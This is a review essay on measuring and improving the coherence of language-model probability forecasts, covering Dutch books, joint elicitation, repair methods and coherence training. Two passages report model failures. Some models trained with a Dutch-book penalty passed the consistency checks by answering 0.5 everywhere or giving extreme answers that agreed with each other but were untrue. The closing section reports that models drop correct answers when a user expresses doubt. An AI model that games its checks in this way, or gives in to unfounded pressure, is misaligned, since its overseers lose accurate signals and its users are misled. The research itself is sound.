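The best evidence on joint elicitation comes from Andrews and Sarkar, who made 365,100 queries about stock returns. They drew 100 pairs of a stock and a date from August to December 2025. Each prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and usually left out the company's name. It asked about the next trading day's return on the same scale, z, which they divided into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. The possible combinations of these ranges give 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. In the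 basic experiment, each query asked about one event.

To find the most profitable Dutch book, a computer treats the model's probabilities as prices. It chooses a stake bᵢ for each event i, which is positive for buying a ticket and negative for selling one. If the return lands in range j, the bettor's profit is

Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event includes range j and 0 if it doesn't. There are four possible profits, one for each range. The computer looks for the stakes that make the smallest of them as large as possible, while the stakes total no more than $1 (ignoring their signs). Mathematicians call this type of problem a linear programme, and computers can solve it quickly.

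One particularly incoherent set of answers included these three probabilities:

- z is between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- z is between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- z is between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The first two events make up the third, so their probabilities should sum to the third's, 0.8167, but they sum to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events for 26.1 cents in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.2 cents. If z lands between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one ticket and pays out the same on another. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 1.1 cents either way.

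Raising the first two answers by 0.0111 each and lowering the third by the same amount is the smallest change that would remove this conflict. A questioner could have told the model that its other two answers implied 0.7833 for the wide range, 0.4334 for the lower half or 0.4167 for the upper half. Andrews and Sarkar measured the conflict but didn't show it to the model.

Of the fifteen models tested on the basic version, GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of about 0.2 cents per dollar staked. The profit reached 1 cent for only 6 of the 100 combinations of stock and date, but it was at least 0.1 cents for 48 of them, far more than rounding could produce. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 19.9 cents. On average, making its 14 answers coherent would have required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The other models, including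 several versions of Claude and GPT-5.6, fell in between.

Questions with more logical connections produced more incoherence. Part of this is automatic, since the bettor can ignore any added questions, so adding them can never reduce the best guaranteed profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were connected. A tightly connected set might include the chance that stock A's return falls in a certain range, and the chances of that happening together with each of the four possible ranges for stock B. Those four chances must sum to the first. A looser set included combinations that didn't complete any such sum. The tighter sets allowed about 0.1 cents more guaranteed profit per dollar when they linked two stocks, and 0.2 cents more when they linked two days.

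### Answering related questions together

Andrews and Sarkar then gave GPT-OSS-120B the same 14 events in groups, one group per query. They again measured incoherence across all 14 answers.

| Events in each query | Incoherence compared with one event per query |
|---|---|
| An event and its complement | Lower |
| Two loosely related events | Higher |
| All 14 events | Almost zero, with about as much left as rounding would cause |

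Showing a model each event together with its complement helps only partly. Probabilities for three of the four ranges determine the other 11 of the 14 answers by addition and subtraction, so coherent answers must satisfy 11 independent equations. Seven of these require the probabilities of an event and its complement to sum to 1, and a model that sees both events can satisfy each one within a single query. The other four connect answers from different queries, where the model can't see its earlier answers. When all 14 events appear together, the model can satisfy every equation as it writes.

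In the loosely related pairs, neither event contained the other. The two usually overlapped, so one answer limited the other but didn't determine it. The model was less coherent when it saw these pairs than when it saw single questions, so showing a model just any second question isn't enough to make it more coherent. The extra question may have distracted the model, like some of the irrelevant notes that Andrews and Sarkar tested.

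The result with all 14 events shows that GPT-OSS-120B can produce coherent probabilities, so its incoherence across separate queries didn't come from an inability to add. But the experiment involved no correction. The model hadn't committed to any answers and nobody told it that two of them clashed, so it never had to decide which earlier judgments to abandon, as a forecaster does after hearing that 0.30, 0.80 and 0.15 can't all be right. It could avoid conflict by choosing four numbers and calculating the other ten, much like the expert whose probabilities all come from one fitted curve.

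Andrews and Sarkar ran these follow-up experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, which they picked partly because early tests suggested it was unusually coherent. A model like Mistral Small 3.2 is far less coherent, so it has more room to improve, but it may also be worse at keeping 14 numbers consistent.

Asking related questions one after another in the same chat comes a little closer to implication feedback, because the model can see its earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues found that this removed most of the contradictions in their forecasting scenarios. But if the first answer is poor, a later answer chosen to fit it may be poor too.

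Lei and Cooper (2026) found some evidence that models become more coherent but less faithful to the observations they are given when they see their own related answers. *Elicitation Matters* describes how they asked models to fill in values of an unknown quantity from a few observations, either one value at a time or all in one query, and sampled 50 responses in each condition. When a model produced the values together, each depended on the ones it had already written. A model could also seem confident at each step of a response and still give a noticeably different set of values on the next run. Agreement within one response is therefore weak evidence that a model has a settled view.

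Results from newer models raise similar doubts. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked for the probabilities of three exhaustive options together, then rescaled them to sum to 1. This brought a limited reduction in one measure of error but no confirmed gain in accuracy. Jhang also notes that joint and separate answers are hard to compare, because a difference between them can come from random variation between the separate calls or from the joint query making the logical rule visible.

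Asking a model for extra numbers can change its judgment. In another of Jhang's experiments, models gave several candidate estimates for each question. Asking them to attach weights to the candidates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems with a calculable right answer. Using those weights to average the candidates changed the error by only about 0.05 points. Someone who asks for four related probabilities to check them may therefore get different answers from someone who asks for only one.

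### Numbers from the data and numbers from the user

GPT-OSS-120B also became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added other figures to the prompt, namely how often the past 60 returns had fallen in each range. These four frequencies are consistent with each other, so a model that stays close to them in every query will give roughly consistent answers.

Telling the model to work out the frequencies for itself had the opposite effect, sharply increasing incoherence. It had to count the returns in each range, use the proportions as starting estimates and then apply its judgment. Andrews and Sarkar don't establish why incoherence rose, but the model may have miscounted or adjusted the proportions differently from one query to the next. Either way, a sensible procedure doesn't guarantee coherent answers if the model carries it out afresh each time.

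A number from the user can do more harm to coherence. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven irrelevant notes, some of which raised incoherence as much as tenfold. The note in which a user guessed 70% from a gut feeling was among the most damaging. It gave the model no information about the stock, and it accompanied questions about both an event and its complement, which can't each have a 70% chance.

Implication feedback would combine these two influences. The implied number is derived from the model's own answers, like the related questions that made the model more coherent, but it arrives in a user's message, like the 70%. If a user tells the model that its answers imply 0.7833, the model could reconsider its answer or merely defer to the user.

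### Returning a model's earlier answers to it

The idea of giving a model its own beliefs as context dates back to at least 2021, when Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues built a system called BeliefBank. It stored a language model's answers to factual questions in a memory, without changing the model's parameters. Andrews and Sarkar cite BeliefBank among work on making a model's assertions agree.

BeliefBank used two mechanisms that together made its answers more consistent and more accurate over time. First, a constraint solver looked for stored beliefs that clashed and reversed some of them, taking into account how strongly the model held each one. Second, the system added relevant stored beliefs to later questions. If the model had already answered that a sparrow is a bird, the system could include that statement in a question about whether sparrows lay eggs.

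The first mechanism is a form of repair, since the solver changed the beliefs without asking the model. An improvement in the whole system therefore doesn't show that the model itself got better at reconciling its beliefs. The second mechanism is an early method similar to implication feedback, but it gave the model background information and didn't ask it to resolve a conflict. The system also treated each belief as either true or false, so the question of how far to move a probability didn't arise.

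Imel and Qi used models to simulate people in a discussion. Each simulated person saw a claim, their own previous probability for it and their neighbours' probabilities, then gave a new probability that only they and their neighbours would see in the next round. To test whether the model's answers depended on the wording, Imel and Qi reversed the claim and every probability in the prompt. For example, if the original claim was that a token is red and the person had given it a probability of 0.25, the reversed claim was that the token is blue and the person's previous probability was 0.75. Both prompts contain the same information, so the two new answers should sum to 1.

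Qwen's paired answers should have summed to 1, but across 2,304 situations taken from a running simulation, the average sum was 1.18. When Imel and Qi restored a source document about the claim, which the simulated person had seen earlier, the average fell to about 0.89, so the bias went from too high to too low. They also tried 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations, where the average sum was about 1.19. Sums below 1 partly cancelled sums above 1 in that average, so the typical error was larger than it suggests, with a mean absolute error of 0.33.

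All three models showed the problem on a cleaner set of 24 invented situations, each with exactly two possible outcomes. The error was two to ten times as large as the change Imel and Qi got by rewording a claim without changing its meaning. Many individual pairs were still perfectly consistent, including 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs when evidence was visible.

Imel and Qi ran pairs of five-round simulations to find out what happens when a model keeps receiving its own answers. Each simulation had eight people, and the second began as the mirror image of the first, with the claim and all the probabilities reversed. If the model's answers didn't depend on the wording, the two would have remained mirror images, but they diverged for every model. With evidence visible, the gap between a person's probability and their mirror image's stayed at roughly 0.23 to 0.28 for Qwen and grew over the rounds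 for Llama and Gemma.

So seeing its own previous number doesn't by itself make a model coherent. But each simulation received only its own earlier answers. A model that had just given 0.60 to "red" saw that 0.60 again in the next round and was never shown the 0.58 it had given to "blue" in the other simulation, so it couldn't see the conflict.

Imel and Qi also tried correcting the answers between rounds. If the model gives q₀ to a claim and q₁ to its complement, the corrected probability of the claim is

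(q₀ + 1 − q₁) / 2

Answers of 0.60 and 0.58 become 0.51 and 0.49. For any single pair, this correction is guaranteed to improve the average Brier score of the two answers by a quarter of the squared error in their sum, or 0.0081 in this example. But the corrected number goes into the next prompt, so over several rounds the model answers different questions than it otherwise would have, and the guarantee no longer applies.

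The table shows the Brier scores after five rounds on six of the invented situations, with evidence visible. A forecaster who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

| Model | Treatment | Original claim | Complementary claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reminder of the rule | 0.000 | 0.229 | 0.115 |
| Qwen3-4B | Averaging | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
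| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reminder of the rule | 0.074 | 0.209 | 0.142 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Averaging | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.276 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Reminder of the rule | 0.247 | 0.334 | 0.290 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Averaging | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

Averaging the answers to the two wordings improved every model's average score, but only Gemma scored better than it had with the better wording alone. Qwen and Llama already answered well when given the original claim, and averaging mixed those answers with much worse ones. Both models got better average scores from the reminder of the rule than from averaging, even though the reminder hadn't reliably made single answers more consistent.

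These small models are a poor guide to how the best current models would behave. Without any treatment, Gemma scored worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, even though the evidence in these situations explicitly stated the correct outcome.

### Repeating a single question

A model can also answer the same question many times while seeing all its earlier answers. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this called prompted predictive resampling. The prompt contains a multiple-choice question and asks for a long series of answers, one letter per line. The researchers calculate the model's probability for each option from its next-word probabilities, so they don't have to ask how confident it is.

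A coherent forecaster can't expect its own probability to drift in a particular direction, because it should then have moved already. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If θₙ stands for the model's probabilities after n answers, the rule is

E[θₙ₊ₖ given the first n answers] = θₙ

where E means the average over the ways the series could continue. Suppose the model currently gives option A a probability of 0.60. If writing another A would raise this to 0.70 and writing any other letter would lower it to 0.45, the average is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.60, and the rule holds. If the two figures were 0.80 and 0.50, the average would be 0.68, and the model's present probability would conflict with its own future ones.

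Llama 3.1 8B broke the rule at first. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the growing list of answers gives the model information about its own uncertainty. A list with only one letter indicates confidence, while a mixed list indicates that several options are plausible.

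The probabilities could also settle without any reconsideration. A model might merely copy, choosing each letter with a probability equal to its share of the answers so far. After six As in ten answers, it would choose A with probability 0.6, so the expected share of As after the eleventh answer would be 6.6 / 11, which is still 0.6. Such a model satisfies the martingale rule whatever its first few answers were. Kim and colleagues note that steady averages are necessary for the rule to hold but don't prove that it does.

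Steadier answers weren't necessarily more accurate. In some runs, Kim and colleagues began the series with "seed" answers, which the model had given when they asked it the plain question separately. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on three tests.

| How the model answered | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 78.0 | 80.5 | 61.2 |
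| Series without seeds | 50.0 | 62.6 | 46.0 |
| Series with one seed | 74.0 | 77.8 | 59.2 |
| Series with five seeds | 78.0 | 80.7 | 61.2 |

Without seeds, the model settled on much less accurate answers than it gave to the plain question. The unusual request for a series of letters may have lowered its accuracy, and it then had only its own poor answers to build on. With five seeds, the early drift shrank and accuracy recovered, so the model clearly became steadier after seeing its own earlier answers. However, the seeds were answers to the same question, so they could show the model how much its answers varied but not whether its beliefs about different events were coherent.

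Kim and colleagues also trained models to skip the unsettled phase. Their self-consistency loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce, compares the model's probabilities at an earlier point in the series with those at a later point:

−Σₐ p_later(a) × log p_earlier(a)

The sum covers every answer option a. Training treats the later probabilities as fixed and adjusts the earlier ones to match. If the model first gives option A a probability of 0.5 and gives it 0.7 a few answers later, training pushes the first probability towards 0.7, whether or not A is correct.

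The training greatly reduced drift in both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on all three tests, although the training questions came only from CommonsenseQA. Its effect on calibration was less consistent. On CommonsenseQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.067 for the trained Llama model with five seeds, compared with 0.107 for the original model answering the plain question. On AI2-ARC, with one seed, the trained model's gap was larger, at 0.194 compared with 0.125. Kim and colleagues warn that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are true.

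Training of this kind changes the model's parameters, so its effects can carry over to new conversations, whereas a correction in a chat ordinarily affects only that chat. Andrews and Sarkar suggest a related approach for probabilities of different events. A developer would ask a model about a group of related events and penalise the whole group of answers by the guaranteed profit from the linear programme. The model might then learn to consider related events even when a user asks about only one.

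## Does greater coherence make forecasts more accurate?

Repairing incoherent forecasts slightly improves their combined accuracy, but it can make individual forecasts worse. More coherent people and models also tend to be more accurate, but making a forecaster more coherent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When researchers used calculations to make a language model's forecasts more coherent, their accuracy didn't reliably improve, and some small models trained to be coherent became less accurate.

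A perfectly accurate forecaster would give 1 to everything that was going to happen and 0 to everything else, and those answers would be coherent. But coherence requires very little knowledge. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question passes their negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It also passes four of their other seven checks, failing only the "but" check and the two conditional checks, one of which would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5.

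### What repair guarantees

The factory forecasts, 0.30 for opening by 2028 and 0.60 for not opening, sum to 0.90 instead of 1. A least-squares repair finds the coherent pair with the smallest sum of squared changes from the original forecasts. Here it adds 0.05 to each, giving 0.35 and 0.65. The table compares the squared errors of this pair with those of the original forecasts and two other coherent pairs.

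| Answers | Both answers, if it opens | Both answers, if it doesn't | First answer alone, if it opens | First answer alone, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.60 (as stated) | 0.850 | 0.250 | 0.4900 | 0.0900 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 (least squares) | 0.845 | 0.245 | 0.4225 | 0.1225 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.720 | 0.320 | 0.3600 | 0.1600 |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.980 | 0.180 | 0.4900 | 0.0900 |

The least-squares repair lowers the combined error by 0.005 whether or not the factory opens. On a graph where each pair of answers is a point, all the coherent pairs lie on a straight line between the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The repair moves the stated point at a right angle to this line, to the nearest point on it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to either end then falls by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*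 (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 theorem of this kind to partial repairs, which enforce only some of the rules of probability but still reduce the summed squared error in every possible outcome.

The guarantee doesn't apply to individual forecasts. If the factory doesn't open, moving the first forecast from 0.30 to 0.35 raises its error from 0.09 to 0.1225. On average, the move reduces that error only if the real chance of opening is above 0.325, and the incoherence isn't evidence of whether it is.

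The guarantee also doesn't extend to most other ways of becoming coherent. Of all the coherent pairs, only those with a chance of opening between about 0.348 and 0.354 have a lower combined error than the original pair in both outcomes. A forecaster who responds to implication feedback by changing just one answer, to reach 0.40 and 0.60 or 0.30 and 0.70, therefore risks a larger error in one of the outcomes. That risk may be worth taking if the forecaster has a reason, beyond coherence, to change that answer rather than the other.

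The guaranteed gain from repair is also small, especially for a model that is already nearly coherent. If the sum of the two answers differs from 1 by 0.02 instead of 0.10, the guaranteed gain is only 0.0002.

Changes this small often make no difference to a decision. Someone who only has to say whether the factory will open would say no at either 0.30 or 0.35. In *What if you are not Bayesian?*, Goodwin, Önkal and Stekler (2018) asked people to revise their probabilities of a recession after seeing new information. Using Bayes' theorem instead would have changed the decision relatively rarely, and the consequences of not using it were typically not serious.

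### Stated probabilities as noisy readings

The argument for repair is stronger if incoherence comes from random error. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare a forecaster to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit the laws of geometry. The surveyor knows that the true positions must fit, and uses this to correct the measurements. Lindley and colleagues likewise assume that a person has coherent probabilities but reports them with some error, so an investigator can use the rules of probability to estimate the coherent probabilities from the reported ones.

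One of their examples uses the factory's numbers, a probability of 0.6 for an event and 0.3 for its complement. They work in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because they expect the errors to be more uniform on that scale. The two probabilities become 0.41 and −0.85. Reversing the sign of the second gives another estimate of the event's log-odds, 0.85. The average of 0.41 and 0.85 is 0.63, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65 for the event and 0.35 for its complement.

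If the two errors are independent and equally large on average, the combined estimate has half the variance of either reading. For example, if each reading has a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds, the plausible range is 0.50 to 0.69 for the direct answer of 0.6, and 0.59 to 0.71 for the combined estimate. The benefit shrinks as the number of possibilities grows. One person estimated the probability that he would die from each of five categories of cause, and his estimates summed to 0.83. The simplest way to make them sum to 1 is to add 0.034 to each, but this reduces the variance by only a fifth.

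Lindley and colleagues also address which answer to change. Leonard Savage had complained that probability theory gives no guidance on this, although people tend to give up the opinions they are less sure of. The method likewise calculates larger changes for less certain answers. If the error in the 0.30 for the factory had twice the standard deviation of the error in the 0.60, the 0.30 would move four times as far, giving 0.38 and 0.62.

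Somebody still has to judge how certain each answer is. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, describe a US defence official who had to estimate the number of Soviet soldiers in Eastern Europe. The official could update a figure from an earlier study, scale up a reliable estimate for part of Poland, or multiply the number of installations by the number of soldiers in each. These calculations gave quite different answers, and coherence gave no reason to prefer any of them. Brown and Lindley add that some analysts avoid such conflicts by asking only the questions they need for one calculation.

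The gain in precision depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. In another example from Lindley and colleagues, a person gives an energy crisis a probability of 0.7. The same person gives it a probability of 0.5 if effective new solar technology arrives and 0.8 if it doesn't, and the technology has an even chance of arriving. These answers imply a probability of 0.65 for the crisis, and the reconciled estimate is 0.67. If the errors are independent, this estimate is three times as precise as the original answer. If the errors have correlations of 0.5, the estimate is still 0.67 but only one and a half times as precise.

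Lindley and colleagues note that people remember their earlier answers, which makes it hard to get independent ones. A language model can avoid this problem by answering each question in a new conversation. But all its answers depend on the same training, so if it has learned something false about factories, the error will probably affect every answer. The method also assumes that stated probabilities reflect underlying coherent ones, and it is uncertain whether models have these.

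Even a perfect estimate of what a forecaster thinks may not be the best forecast. In the example with 0.6 and 0.3, Lindley and colleagues also consider what an investigator should believe after hearing those answers. If the investigator starts at even odds and considers the forecaster fairly good at telling the two outcomes apart, the investigator should give the event a probability of 0.77, not 0.65. In the factory example, repair raises the chance of opening from 0.30 to 0.35, but the investigator should lower it to 0.23. In a more extreme case, a weather forecaster gives rain a 0.6 chance before every wet day and 0.4 before every dry one. Those forecasts can be coherent, but a listener who knows the pattern can be sure of rain on hearing 0.6.

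Lindley and colleagues briefly consider implication feedback as an alternative to their calculations. An investigator could tell people to resolve their own inconsistencies however they think best. They accept that this would often be possible but prefer an explicit model because it shows what information is needed to resolve them. They don't compare the accuracy of the two approaches.

### Coherent people in a crowd

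Early studies found little sign that well-informed people tend to give coherent answers, a link that would make coherence useful for identifying them. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reviews two studies, from 1988 and 1994, that found no significant correlation between people's coherence and their calibration. In the 1988 study, the researchers also calculated the probabilities of combined events from people's simpler judgments, but these were no better calibrated than the probabilities people gave directly. Wright and colleagues compare coherence to the reliability of a measuring instrument, since a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long gives consistent but wrong measurements.

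Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, object that these studies were too small to detect a correlation reliably. The measure of incoherence also let errors in opposite directions cancel out. They tested the idea in another way, by giving coherent people more influence on a group's average answer. For each person, they found the nearest coherent answers and calculated the distance moved, ι, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. One of their formulas for a person's weight is

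e^(−β × ι)

where β sets how heavily incoherence counts against someone. The factory answers have an ι of 0.071. With β = 10, the person who gave them would have a weight of 0.49, while a perfectly coherent person would have a weight of 1.

Collins and colleagues applied this to data from 58 students who had judged statements on 60 general-knowledge topics. One topic included the statements that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Weighting by coherence reduced the group's error by up to 21.4% compared with a plain average. Both averages used repaired answers, so this gain came from the weighting, not the repair.

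The weights worked better when related statements were far apart. In one of the two experiments, students judged a statement from every other topic before they saw the next one about the moon. A student who is guessing can easily make three neighbouring answers consistent but will struggle to do so after dozens of other questions, while one who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 1, 0 and 1 without thinking about consistency. Weights based on a student's coherence on other topics helped much less, and gave almost no improvement when related statements were together.

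Implication feedback shows people which of their answers conflict, so those who know nothing about a topic can become as coherent as those who know a lot. Coherence then stops being a useful sign of knowledge, even if nobody's forecasts have become worse.

Coherence is more directly connected to accuracy when the right answer follows from the rules of probability. In a second set of data, 2,858 people received some probabilities about two species of turtle and their genes, and had to work out others. Bayes' theorem determined the correct answers. Weighting by coherence reduced the error by up to 38.0%. However, four people received full weight because they had answered 0.50 every time, which happened to be coherent. With the strongest weighting, groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25 because they were more likely to include one of these people. Both the 21.4% and the 38.0% are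 the best results from many combinations of group size and formula, so an analyst choosing a combination in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

### Coherent models

Paleka and colleagues looked for a similar relationship across eight language models from 2024, tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models forecast events that had happened after their training data ended, so the researchers could calculate Brier scores as well as incoherence. In the table, a correlation near 1 means forecasters who broke the rule more severely were less accurate.

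| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks were the best guides to accuracy. On news questions, the three checks that correlated most highly with accuracy were the three that a forecaster fails by always answering 0.5. Checks that are harder to pass without knowledge may be better guides to accuracy, but the evidence is mixed, because the "but" check was a poor guide on questions from forecasting sites. On news questions, forecasters that were more incoherent about negations tended to be more accurate.

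The individual figures are uncertain because Paleka and colleagues had few forecasters to compare. Some of the twenty correlations for individual checks will be high by luck. The correlations also depend on the measure of incoherence. On forecasting-site questions, the correlation for the expected evidence check was 0.20 with one measure and 0.77 with another.

General ability also explains part of the relationship, since a better model may be both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and found correlations of 0.55 for forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for news questions. The combined coherence score was therefore only a slightly better guide to forecasting accuracy than an exam that involves no forecasting. The conditional check was a much better guide,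 but it was also the best of the ten checks.

Accuracy may also produce coherence. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for accurate forecasts. Afterwards, its answers broke fewer of Paleka and colleagues' rules, although the training hadn't targeted coherence. A forecaster with a better understanding of events should give answers that fit together better, even if it never checks them against one another.

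### Making one model more coherent

To find out whether coherence itself improves accuracy, researchers have to change a forecaster's coherence and see what happens. Paleka and colleagues did this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster, built around GPT-4o mini. It answers a question in three steps:

1. Generate one or more logically related questions, such as whether the factory will fail to open.
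2. Ask the original model for a probability for each question.
3. Find the coherent probabilities with which a bettor could make the largest guaranteed profit against those answers, and return the one for the original question.

For the factory, the original answers of 0.30 and 0.60 would become 0.348 and 0.652, almost the same as the least-squares repair gives. Lindley and colleagues' method gives the same numbers, because the most profitable bet against a pair of complements comes from averaging their log-odds. This is repair, because the model is never shown the conflict.

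ArbitrageForecaster's answers can still be incoherent. Suppose the model gives a question a probability of 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. ArbitrageForecaster answers the first question by combining 0.5 and 0.6, which gives about 0.55, and the second by combining 0.6 and 0.7, which gives about 0.65. The two answers are still 0.10 apart. Paleka and colleagues therefore also applied ArbitrageForecaster to its own answers, up to four times, although this was expensive.

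They tried it with the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, and with negation and paraphrase together. The method made the forecasts more coherent on whichever checks it used, and repeating it helped further. The gain was largest for negation and smallest for expected evidence. Correcting for paraphrases didn't undo the improvement on negations. But the forecasts didn't become reliably more coherent on other checks or reliably more accurate.

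This is compatible with the guarantee for repair, which covers the combined error on a set of related questions. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer to the original question, which can get worse even if the combined error falls. Averaging would still help if the two answers had independent errors of similar size. The lack of a reliable gain suggests that the errors were shared, the generated questions got worse answers, or any benefit was too small to detect.

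Dragonevskiy found that repairing incoherent answers could raise or lower the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on questions of fact. Repairing its answers about claims and their negations raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%. Making its answers agree across two wordings of a claim lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.8%. Repair can reduce squared error and still produce more wrong answers. For example, if a model gives a true claim 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another, averaging them to 0.45 lowers the summed squared error from 0.625 to 0.605 but puts both answers, instead of one, on the wrong side of 0.5.

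ArbitrageForecaster shows why a correlation between coherence and accuracy across models is a poor guide to what will happen when someone makes one of them more coherent. A model that knows more about the world may be more coherent because of that knowledge, but a program that makes a less knowledgeable model equally coherent doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Coherence may therefore be useful for choosing between models but do little to improve the chosen one.

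Besides making forecasts consistent, implication feedback might lead a model to recall a relevant fact or notice that it misread a question, which could improve its forecast. ArbitrageForecaster doesn't give the model a chance to do this, so its results don't rule out such an improvement, but the correlations don't show that it would happen.

### Training for coherence

Developers can also change the model itself by penalising incoherent answers during training. Dragonevskiy argues that learning to predict text won't remove incoherence on its own. Suppose half the authors in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A perfect predictor of this text would use a question's style as a clue to its author, so it might give the claim a probability of 0.75 in one style and 0.25 in the other. A bettor could then buy a ticket that pays $1 if the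 claim is true for 25 cents and sell the same ticket for 75 cents. More data wouldn't help, because both answers are correct predictions of what the authors would write.

Some training methods have already made models more coherent. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Betz and Richardson, who improved the coherence of models trained on synthetic data by having them train themselves further. Kim and colleagues' loss for repeated answers, described earlier, made a model's probabilities steadier over a series. Other methods are only proposals: Andrews suggests the Dutch-book penalty mentioned earlier, and Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model on the output of ArbitrageForecaster.

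Dragonevskiy trained models with a Dutch-book penalty. For a claim and its negation, the penalty was half the difference between 1 and the sum of their probabilities, which is 0.05 for the factory answers. A similar penalty applied when the model answered the same question differently in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. The first experiment added these penalties to ordinary training on facts. The second experiment gave them less weight and added a Brier penalty for wrong answers to claims whose truth was known.

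| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Median incoherence on negations | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| First experiment: facts only (4 runs) | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| First experiment: Dutch-book penalty added (4 runs) | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Second experiment: facts only (10 runs) | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Second experiment: both penalties added (10 runs) | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

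In the first experiment, the Dutch-book penalty almost eliminated incoherence on negations, but two of the four runs produced models that did no better than chance on the chains of inference. Dragonevskiy found that some of the failed models gave every claim a probability near 0.5, while others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. Either strategy reduces the penalty without requiring any knowledge.

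The Brier penalty mostly prevented this in the second experiment, where eight of the ten runs counted as stable. It seems to have mattered more than the reduced weight, because four further runs with the Dutch-book penalty at full weight also did well. The difference in factual accuracy between 83% and 85% is within the variation between runs. The second experiment therefore shows that a model can become much more coherent without losing accuracy, but it gives little reason to think that coherence made the model more accurate.

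The training generalised better than ArbitrageForecaster. In the second experiment, the models became more coherent on transitive relations, which the penalty hadn't covered (if mountain A is higher than B, and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C). In the first experiment, their coherence on combinations of claims didn't clearly improve. With Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the two penalties together again reduced incoherence without lowering factual accuracy. A seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen was less stable, and its factual accuracy fell to 51% in one of four runs. In a small follow-up, changing the weights of the penalties prevented such failures. All these tests used known facts or simple inferences, so it isn't clear how the training would affect forecasts of uncertain events.

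Paleka and colleagues had warned that a model trained on consistency checks may learn to pass them without forecasting any better, and the failed runs illustrate this risk. They suggest choosing checks at random or having a second model invent checks that the first is likely to fail. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version of the second idea, in which a small network learned where to bet against the model. It chose between pairs of logically related claims and decoy pairs that weren't logically related. By the end, it was placing 75% of its stakes on the related pairs, up from about 50%, and the model it trained became about as coherent as before.

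An opponent like this can only find contradictions, so developers still need known outcomes to detect answers that are consistent but false. But consistency checks are most attractive for forecasts about the distant future, whose outcomes aren't known yet. For those, developers would have to hope that accuracy learned from shorter-term questions carries over.

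## How readily do models give way when challenged?

Many language models abandon correct answers when a user expresses doubt without offering a reason or an alternative. How often they do this depends on the model, the wording of the challenge and how much the model reasons before replying. Some models adopt a wrong answer from the user almost as readily as a right one. But models also tend to keep an answer that appears in the conversation as their own, sometimes despite good advice to change it.

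These results provide a baseline for implication feedback. A user who tells a model that its answers imply 0.24 rather than 0.15 also casts doubt on the 0.15 and supplies a number to replace it. If the model would have moved as far after "Are you sure?", or after being given any other number, the implication made no difference.

### Early findings

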